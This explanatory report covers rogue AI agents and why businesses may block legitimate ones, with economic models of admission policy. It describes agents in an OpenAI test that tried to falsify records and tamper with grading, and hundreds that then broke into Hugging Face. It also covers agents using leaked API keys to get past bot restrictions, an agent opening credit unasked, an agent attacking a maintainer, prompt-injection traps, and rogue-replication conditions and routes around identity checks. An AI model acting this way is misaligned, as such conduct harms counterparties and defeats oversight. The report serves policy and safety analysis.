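# How rogue AI agents could cost legitimate AI agents their access to websites, banks and platforms

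## What is a rogue AI agent, and how does a website know who is visiting?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in steps, such as browsing, writing, buying or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, takes it, checks the outcome and repeats this loop until the task ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, classes a program as an agent only if it runs this loop. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight".

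Websites, banks and online platforms developed around human visitors and now have to decide how to treat agents. Some agents cause harm, and a business usually cannot tell them from harmless ones. If the harm becomes common enough, the business may come to suspect all agents and either turn them away or put up an identity gate, a check that admits a visitor only after it proves who it is or who stands behind it. Either response has side effects for people who did nothing wrong. A customer's shopping agent cannot get in, a small developer's agent is not on any approved list, and a site that used to be open starts requiring identification. Parts of this sequence have already happened. Agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and some retailers and banks began refusing agents. A lasting population of agents that sustains itself online would push businesses hardest toward these restrictions,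 but it is still hypothetical.

### Who is who

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and Huang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that compares products in a web browser and buys one. If a woman asks such an agent to find and order a washing machine for under £500, she is the user, the company that runs the agent is its operator, and the shop is the counterparty. A counterparty is any website, platform, bank or person the agent deals with. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user. An agent is legitimate as long as it acts for an identifiable person or organisation and stays within the permission they have given it.

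Now suppose the shop offers 10% off to new credit customers, and the agent opens a credit account in her name to bring the price under budget. Nobody wanted it to do that, so it has become a rogue agent, one that acts against the intentions of whoever runs it or that nobody controls. A rogue population is a large number of rogue agents that keep themselves running by acquiring money and computing power and copying themselves. It is roughly like a computer worm that can also pay for its own servers.

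### Four cases that look alike from outside

When an agent harms a shop or a bank, quite different things may have gone wrong behind it.

A rogue agent may have lost its controller. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run on blockchains, which are ledgers that thousands of independent computers maintain together. People set up these agents to trade or sell analysis. Each agent's earnings go into its own wallet and pay for the computing it runs on, so it can keep running after its owner dies. Ownerless agents are speculative, but the wallets and rented computing already exist.

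A rogue agent may also be a company's agent that has exceeded its instructions. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, imagine an agent told to reduce cancellations. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists real cases, most from developers' own testing, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

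A stranger can also hijack a legitimate agent. Agents read web pages and messages as they work, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. Sometimes a plain request is enough. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. Such an agent counts as rogue while the hijack lasts, since it is working against its operator.

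An agent that does what a criminal operator wants is not rogue. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. Training models to follow their operators more faithfully would make company agents overstep less often, but it would not reduce this kind of crime, because the agents already obey the criminals.

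A business harmed by an AI agent sees only part of the evidence, as Chocron and colleagues explain. It can see the harmful actions, the accounts that performed them and the network traffic. The company that supplies the AI model has logs that tie each session to a customer, but no efficient way to find the right session. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack while OpenAI was separately looking into odd behaviour in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The same problem arises with human attackers, but agents make it worse because they act at machine speed across many systems and sometimes nobody intends the harm.

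### Rogue replication

The idea of a persistent population of rogue agents can be traced fairly clearly to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. METR had laid the groundwork in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which lists four abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing copies on new machines, and changing strategy when one fails.

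An agent can go rogue without a dramatic escape. The 2023 paper does not include escape among the required abilities, because a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could leak or be stolen. Reid and colleagues describe copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has switched them off. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a developer launches the agent, for profit or as an experiment, and leaves it to run on its own.

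Then it needs an income. Qu and colleagues put the condition as an inequality, where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, say a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. There is little evidence that agents can meet this condition. Qu and colleagues mention one agent whose builder reported that it made about $200 in a week from some 2,000 machine-written blog posts, and another system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. A week at that rate costs $168, which $200 would roughly cover, but the two figures come from unrelated systems. They also cite a benchmark of freelance jobs on which agents succeeded 2.5% of the time. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's Opus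 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these trials.

An agent with its own money still runs on somebody's computer, often under an account that required identification, and the host can still close that account. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably pass. There are ways around these checks. Qu and colleagues point to sellers of computing that accept cryptocurrency, and Air and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that models could break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies of themselves there without an account.

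Rogue agents can resist shutdown by copying themselves. Qu and colleagues write the condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies must appear faster than anyone removes old ones. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. The population shrinks if hosts find and close a copy after five days, but grows if they take twenty, even though every copy eventually dies. At the last stage in Qu and colleagues' scheme, the agents also rewrite their own methods as platforms change their defences.

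These stages depend heavily on other people and businesses. A rogue agent needs customers or victims to bring in money, some way of receiving it, and usually a host that will rent it a machine. Legitimate agents use many of the same businesses. An identity check at a hosting company raises the rogue agent's costs and slows its copying, which is a good reason to require one, but an honest agent that wants to rent a server has to pass the same check.

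### How far agents could get in 2026

METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, after gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examined "rogue deployments", which are sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

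According to 80,000 Hours, the foothold would have been enough to run about one copy of a leading model. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model estimated that the company would catch a real one within days, or weeks at most. The motive was mundane, since training rewards models for finishing hard tasks and extra computing power helps them do that. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

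It is less clear how much this tells us about the open internet. An agent inside an AI company can use expensive computers without paying for them, which makes a rogue deployment easy to start, but the company also holds the logs and can shut the agent down. Starting is harder on the open internet, but Reid and colleagues note that no single party can enforce a shutdown there once a population of agents has spread. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

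### What reaches a server when an agent visits

Each visit comes from a network address, which shows roughly where the connection originates and whether it belongs to a data centre or a home. Reputation services keep lists of addresses with a bad history. An agent running on its user's laptop has the user's address. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites they had built for the purpose and observed that some cloud services also route their agents through home connections.

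When a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection with a website, it lists the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of that list are often characteristic of a particular program. The software then sends a request that includes a name for itself, but a program can give any name. Many agents control an ordinary browser, so the name they send is the same as a human visitor's.

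A script on the page can collect more. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a set-up that records clicks, typing, scrolls and mouse movements to the millisecond, as well as the network details. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. Using only browser characteristics, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, the classifier scored about 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect, mainly because different agents on the same kind of computer looked identical. Using behaviour instead, it scored 0.999. People moved the mouse in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button, and typing and scrolling also differed. The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task that was missing from the training data, but adding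 the browser characteristics raised it above 0.93. Wang and colleagues expect the gap between agents' and people's behaviour to narrow as agents imitate people more closely.

If the visitor logs in, the website can also tie the visit to an account, and perhaps to a payment card. But an agent that works inside a user's own browser can use any account the user is logged in to there.

All these signals help a website identify what software is visiting and, at best, whose account it is using, but not what the software is there to do. A hijacked agent has the same address, browser, typing rhythm and login just after the hijack as it had just before. Two copies of one shopping agent look the same at the checkout even if one is buying a concert ticket for its user and the other is buying the first of four hundred for a tout. Some operators now attach cryptographic signatures to their agents' requests,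 but these establish only who sent the request, not its purpose.

### Mistakes and lists

A filter produces a false positive when it refuses a harmless visitor and a false negative when it admits a harmful one. Whether a decision counts as an error depends on what the site wants to keep out. Wang and colleagues tested their seven agents against the free bot controls from Cloudflare, whose services more than a fifth of websites use. Six agents finished their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots. A publisher that wants no agents at all would count the six admissions as false negatives, but a shop that fears fraud and would gladly sell to a customer's agent would count them as correct and the blocking of Manus as the only error, a false positive.

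Websites can filter visitors with a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist lets in everyone except the visitors it names, so a new rogue agent gets through until somebody adds it. An allowlist refuses visitors by default unless somebody has approved them, which also keeps out new honest agents. According to Fayolle and colleagues, website administrators could once rely on a fairly stable allowlist of well-known crawlers, such as the one that indexes pages for Google, and block anything else that behaved unexpectedly. Now they may want to block crawlers that gather training data but admit an agent running an errand for a customer, and the old allowlist doesn't help much with that.

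## Have rogue agents already made businesses turn AI agents away?

As far as anyone can show, rogue agents have mostly not made businesses turn AI agents away. In 2026, rogue agents caused serious trouble and a growing number of websites refused agents. But most of the refusals with a known starting date began before July, when the best-documented incident took place, and the businesses usually had other reasons for them.

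### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some had an impossible task because the flaw they had to use did not offer a way in.

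Most of what outsiders know about the next five days comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. They found that an agent with an impossible task had started a message board on the evening of 8 July. Every agent could install software from a shared store and create folders there that the others could see, so they used the folders to pass messages. More than fifty agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

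The agents were trying to get a passing score. They quickly worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI never built this check, so the calculated flag would have worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected. They tried to swap the target program for an easier one, falsify their own records and tamper with the grading. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments.

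This work led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, which about 700 agents joined. METR concluded that they joined mainly to learn how the grader worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They count as rogue agents because no criminal was directing them and no stranger had hijacked them.

METR's figures are approximate. Its data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. There were also so many long transcripts that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report marks every important removal. METR had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, so the motive is less certain than the sequence of events.

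### The German wiki and the FBI statistics site

In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the posts. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the researchers believed these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The agents on the wiki had permission to use the web, so they could reach it without breaking out of anything.

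Volunteers soon found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new finds within hours of the Reuters report, and other volunteers joined in. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where some coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

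The researcher Kenneth DeGraff also found agents collecting exposed API keys, which are digital passcodes that let a program use an online service. Someone had left one of the keys on an obscure page of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents used such keys to pull figures from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. Nolan notes that the agents got around restrictions on bots to reach data that the FBI publishes anyway, and did not break into a private database. Even this mild case is a problem for websites that rely on keys, because the site's operators would have seen a valid key and could easily have blamed its owner.

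Much of this remains unconfirmed. Nolan counted at least 12 additional websites, while the volunteers told Axios they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company. A familiar name or phrase suggests that two posts came from similar agents, but it does not show who ran them. At the time of the Axios report, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki among these sites. It had separately said that the Hugging Face attackers targeted some other sites less seriously, and it was promising a framework for disclosing similar events.

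On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the suit concerns one operator's conduct, a ruling against OpenAI would be little help to a shop deciding whether to admit another company's agent.

### Were any of these agents sustaining themselves?

None of these accounts describes a self-sustaining rogue population. The Hugging Face attackers ran on computing that OpenAI was paying for, and their numbers grew because OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. A population with its own money and servers could have carried on. The reports about the wikis also do not mention agents earning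 an income, renting machines or installing copies of themselves.

The agents did pass work on. About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, and the founder gave the newcomer a dossier of its own research so far. The newcomer became the main organiser. Notes on a public wiki could help later agents in the same way, long after the agents that wrote them had stopped. This persistence is modest and still depends on somebody launching the next batch of agents, but it would make a rogue population harder to clear up if one ever formed.

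### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, began well before this. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents around November 2024. Perplexity agreed, then started again. Amazon sent a formal demand in November 2025 and sued, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person and for refusing to stop.

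On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected systems while the case continued, and to delete customer data that the agents had collected there. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court did not consider the customer's permission enough, because Amazon had refused the agents access. If that reasoning had stood, any website could have used anti-hacking law against an agent after telling its operator to stay away.

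The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order in March. On 4 August the court threw it out.

The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Comet's agent takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, which the customer's computer carries out on Amazon's website. Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon,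 with the agent's help. They called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

This protection is limited. The judges left open whether an operator would be liable if its agent ran in the cloud and contacted websites from the operator's own servers. They also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asked how the ruling affects those customers. If the customer is the one accessing the site, Amazon might have a claim against her rather than against Perplexity.

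The appeals court was not persuaded by Amazon's security concerns either. It found the other evidence of harm, such as the claim that Comet might not choose the best price or product, weak and abstract. But the judges were reviewing an order from March, so their ruling did not address what agents did at Hugging Face in July.

Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) noted that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.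 The case was then continuing in the lower court, with no order in force against Comet.

### Amazon and Meta's Muse

Amazon still did not have to let agents in after losing on appeal. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

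Amazon objected that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, which would be a security risk, and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. It also accused Muse of scraping account data. Its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so that people see products unrelated to their history, is at least partly commercial. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that it uses them from secure storage. Constantin reports no direct reply from Meta to the block.

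Perplexity has a simpler explanation for Amazon's behaviour. RetailWire quotes its side as arguing that AI agents don't see Amazon's advertising and can't be talked into buying extra products. Amazon also has a rival service to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that Amazon put an AI assistant in its search bar in May. A customer who asks Muse what to buy has less reason to ask Amazon's assistant.

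Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon had not followed this reasonable principle with its own experimental buying tool. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), the tool copied the listings of Sarah Burzio, a stationery seller who did not sell on Amazon, and placed orders with her shop for Amazon's customers.

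Still, Amazon probably has reasons besides competition for wanting to know which visitors are agents. Its policy for agents used by sellers also requires them to identify themselves and to leave when Amazon asks, even though these agents don't compete with Amazon for shoppers as Muse does. Security may therefore explain some of Amazon's conditions, but rivalry better explains why it wants to exclude outside shopping agents altogether.

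### Other websites that refused agents

In October, The Verge reported that users of Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct had found that some large websites no longer let their agents complete tasks. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they were blocking agents from customer accounts for security reasons. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) excerpts the report.

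Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. This looks like a commercial decision. Paying for a licence may identify the operator, which helps if something goes wrong, but it doesn't stop a stranger from hijacking the agent later.

Delta Air Lines prevents AI agents from booking tickets for users. It may want to avoid liability, since a ticket for the wrong day is expensive to undo and the passenger, the airline and the agent's operator may disagree about who should pay. It may also have a commercial reason. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that businesses with a direct relationship to their customers do not want an intermediary to take over that relationship and a share of the profit. The article does not establish which reason mattered more to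 Delta.

eBay's ban took effect in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. Its updated user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. The emphasis on human review suggests that eBay was concerned about unintended purchases. The permission exception also lets eBay choose which AI companies it works with.

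News publishers were also early to block AI bots. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and Time were blocking them by default and admitting approved ones through allowlists. The publishers were concerned about AI companies copying their articles.

Open-source projects, in which volunteers maintain software that anyone may use and improve, had a different problem. AI tools made it very easy to submit code changes and reports of flaws, but a volunteer still had to read each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards for reported security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, required a human who understood the code to stand behind each contribution. In February one of its maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, turned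 down a change that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainers had adopted the rule before this incident because poor contributions were using up their time.

Some websites may be blocking AI agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaking agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy data in bulk, as one reason for blocks, alongside security and deliberate exclusion. Neely likewise describes agents triggering defences that websites built against scrapers and fraud. Users say that Cars.com and Amtrak used to work with their agents and no longer do. The Verge took this as a hint that companies might be quietly blocking agents, but a routine update to a bot filter could look the same to users.

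### Did the incidents cause any of this?

Amazon, eBay and the news publishers all restricted AI agents before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't have prompted them to. Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop in about late 2024. *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (Modern Retail, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Amazon added six more AI crawlers, including ones from Meta and Google, to the public file that tells bots where they may not go. By that November the file also listed the agent that ChatGPT uses to look things up when a user asks a question, according to Modern Retail (2025). The bans at eBay and the news publishers' allowlists followed. The agents on the chemistry wiki were active as early as May, but public reports about them came only in September, so retailers are unlikely to have been reacting to them before then.

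The refusals that came to light in September and October are harder to judge, because the incidents had become public around the time Meta released a new shopping agent, Muse. Amazon could not have blocked Muse before its release, and it had treated Comet in much the same way a year earlier. Amazon's published objections to Muse concern logins, disclosure and personalisation. None of those reported by Constantin mentions Hugging Face or the German wiki.

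Better evidence would be a business that accepted agents in June, refused them in September and gave the incidents as its reason. Cars.com and Amtrak come closest, if users' reports are right, but their reasons are unknown. Other companies gave agents more access. By October Meta had made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify, which provides online storefronts to other businesses, had opened its network to agents. A general fear of rogue agents would have made those agreements less likely. But they are consistent with a narrower caution, in which a retailer admits agents from a large company it has a deal with and remains wary of the rest.

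The incidents may still damage trust more than they have so far. Outside researchers discovered the wiki activity, and OpenAI faced criticism for not disclosing it. A shop that admits an agent because it trusts the operator relies on that operator to notice and disclose problems. Businesses that already wanted to exclude agents for commercial reasons can now point to real cases when they cite security, which makes it harder to tell which motive is behind a ban.

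### The customer behind the agent

Meta argues, in Neely's summary, that a business that blocks a personal agent also turns away the customer who sent it. The potential trade is large. OpenAI's web-reading agents help with around 50 million shopping queries a day, according to a working paper by the company's economic researchers cited by Modern Retail.

How much a retailer loses by refusing an AI agent depends on whether the customer still shops there. Suppose Amazon refuses the agents of a hundred customers, and ninety of them shop on its site themselves. Amazon loses ten sales, but it can show advertisements to the other ninety customers and may make more money overall. A little-known shop that refused a hundred customers' agents might see only twenty of those customers again. A dominant retailer therefore has much more freedom to refuse agents than its smaller competitors, which may help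 explain why Walmart was willing to make a deal with Meta and Amazon was not.

Admitting agents also has drawbacks, even when the customers are real. Burzio was not worried at first when strange orders began to arrive from Amazon's buying tool. "We were getting customers," she told Bloomberg Law. Then the complaints started, because the AI-generated listings did not always match what she sold.

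## Why would honest agents be refused along with rogue ones?

A shop that cannot tell rogue agents from honest ones has to treat them all alike. If the rogue agents cost it more than the honest ones bring in, it is better off refusing every agent, even if nearly all are honest. Economists worked out much of this logic in the 1970s, starting with the market for used cars.

### Good cars and lemons

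In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) wanted to explain why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. After a while, an owner knows whether the car is good or a "lemon", meaning a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which is too high for a lemon and too low for a good car. Many owners of good cars therefore keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

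The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives a simpler version with two qualities of goods. As an invented example, suppose a good car is worth $6,000 to buyers and a lemon $2,000, and owners of good cars want at least $5,000. If one car in five is a lemon, the average car is worth $5,200 to buyers, and good cars still sell. If half are lemons, the average is worth only $4,000, so owners of good cars stop selling, even though buyers would have paid $5,500 for a car they could trust. Akerlof considered this lost trade the main cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

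With AI agents, the website is roughly in the buyer's position. But a buyer who worries about lemons can offer less money, whereas a shop mostly decides whether to let an agent in. It could charge for entry, but that may drive away the visitors it wants. Akerlof saw this in medical insurance for people over 65, where the healthiest customers drop out first as the premium rises, so there may be no price at which the insurer can afford to sell. Similarly, a $5 entry charge would deter a customer comparing washing machines far more readily than a fraudster who expects to make $200. The Academy's paper describes a related result by Stiglitz and Weiss, who showed that a bank worried about bad loans may do better to limit its lending than to raise its interest rate.

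A rogue agent can also cost a business hundreds of times what an honest visit brings in, whereas the buyer of a lemon loses at most the purchase price. The seller of a lemon knows it is defective, but an operator may not know that a stranger has hijacked its agent.

Another of Akerlof's examples is closer to the agent case because it also involves accepting or rejecting someone. An employer who can't tell which applicants are well qualified may turn down everyone from a minority group, judging each person by what the employer believes about the group. Training then does little for the individual applicant, since most of the benefit goes to the group's average. An operator that spends money making its agents safer has the same problem if shops judge all agents together.

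Real markets don't always unravel as the model predicts. A direct test on used pickup trucks, mentioned in the Academy's paper, found no support for the prediction. According to the paper, such effects are hard to measure partly because buyers and sellers have already found ways around the problem.

### When does it pay to admit agents?

A business can work out roughly how many rogue visits it can tolerate. Let q be the share of agent visits that are rogue, v the average gain from an honest visit, and L the average loss from a rogue one. Admitting every agent earns the business, per visit,

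(1 − q)v − qL

Refusing every agent earns nothing. Admission therefore pays only if (1 − q)v is greater than qL, which rearranges to

q < v/(v + L)

In an illustrative example, a shop makes $2 from each honest visit and loses $200 from each rogue one, so it breaks even when 2/202, or about 1%, of visits are rogue. Out of 1,000 visits, nine rogue ones leave it with a profit of $182, but ten leave it with a loss of $20. In the same example, a bank makes 10 cents from each honest visit, because the customer is only checking a balance or paying a bill, and loses $5,000 when a rogue agent empties an account. It breaks even at about one rogue visit in 50,000, so it would be right to refuse a group of agents that was 99.99% honest, where one visit in 10,000 would be rogue.

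Visits by criminals' agents also count towards q, since the business can't tell them from visits by rogue ones. Because q is the share of visits rather than of agents, a rogue agent that returns a thousand times counts a thousand times. This is one reason a lasting rogue population would be worse for honest agents than an occasional incident.

The gain v is also smaller if customers would still come without an agent, as many of a dominant retailer's would. If nine in ten would do so and spend as much, admitting an agent gains the shop an average of only 20 cents instead of $2, and its limit drops from 1% to 0.1%.

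### Checking agents instead of refusing them

A business doesn't have to choose between admitting everyone and refusing everyone if it can check each visitor. Say a check costs c per visit, catches a share d of the rogue agents and wrongly refuses a share f of the honest ones. The business then earns, per visit,

(1 − q)(1 − f)v − q(1 − d)L − c

Checking beats refusing whenever this is above zero. Take a check that costs 5 cents, catches 95% of rogue agents and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. If 5% of visits are rogue, the shop loses $8.10 per visit by admitting everyone and makes about $1.25 per visit with the check. When rogue visits are very rare, though, the check costs more than it saves. The best policy for each business depends on how common they are:

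| | Admit everyone | Check everyone | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Fewer than 1 in 1,270 visits are rogue | Between 1 in 1,270 and 15.5% | More than 15.5% |
| Bank | Fewer than 1 in 86,000 | Between 1 in 86,000 and 1 in 5,600 | More than 1 in 5,600 |

The check makes the shop about sixteen times more tolerant and the bank about nine times. The bank gains less because 5 cents is half of what it makes from an honest visit.

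These results depend heavily on the detection rate. If the check catches only half of the rogue agents, the shop's limit falls to 1.8%, not much better than with no check. For the bank, the check is then not the best choice at any share of rogue visits. The check may not catch even half. Wang and colleagues' classifier was very good at telling agents from people, but a shop that wants to admit agents has to tell honest agents from rogue ones, and a hijacked agent clicks and types just as it did before.

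### How refusal feeds itself

Refusals at some sites can make agents riskier for the others. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 agent visits, 80 of them rogue, which is below its limit, and makes $3,840. Then several large websites shut agents out. Shopping agents are much less useful without those sites, so half of the honest users give up on theirs. Rogue agents are slower to leave, because one successful fraud makes up for many failed visits. The shop now gets 4,960 honest visits and the same 80 rogue ones, and loses $6,080, so it has to shut agents out as well.

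An honest operator can hide what its agent is instead of leaving. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the Amazon case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to give Comet's agent a distinctive "user-agent string", the name that a program sends with each request. Such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, and Perplexity would have gained nothing from providing it.

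Hiding can lead to legal liability even where hacking law does not apply, as Ropes & Gray show with an older case. The data company hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit decided that this was not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company with a name and a bank account, but a rogue agent has neither. Strict terms of service therefore mostly discourage honest operators from hiding their agents, so a larger share of the agents that still hide are rogue.

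### Two letters to Bruce Schneier

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2 September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two letters whose writers described themselves as autonomous AI agents.

The first writer, signing as Tenner, had a rented server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. Its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, get around identity checks or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reported that no identity check stopped it in twenty hours, because other barriers always came first, including CAPTCHAs (tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) and blocks on network addresses in data centres. Tenner stated at the top of everything it posted that it was an AI, and complained that this made no difference: "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403." A 403 is the code a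 web server returns when it refuses a request.

The second letter concerned Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Its writer read the signup forms of the 257 forums that require an application and found eight with instructions meant to trap AI agents. The largest forum told bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer 24+24. A person would skip the line, but a naive agent would write 48 and reveal itself. Another forum hid its instruction in 59 characters that don't show on the screen. This defensive use of prompt injection catches agents that obey whatever they read, so it may stop a hobbyist's well-meaning agent but miss one that a careful criminal can build to ignore such lines.

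It is unclear how autonomous the writers were. When a reader wondered whether a person was posing as an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that both letters read like AI writing. Tenner's account of its refusals relies on its own records, while the second writer published its survey tool, so others can repeat the count. Eight forums out of 257 is only about 3%. But Tenner's argument about incentives holds even if a person wrote the letter. Labelling itself honestly doesn't help an agent on a website that refuses all agents, and puts it at a disadvantage on one that refuses only labelled agents.

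### Signals, warranties and bonds

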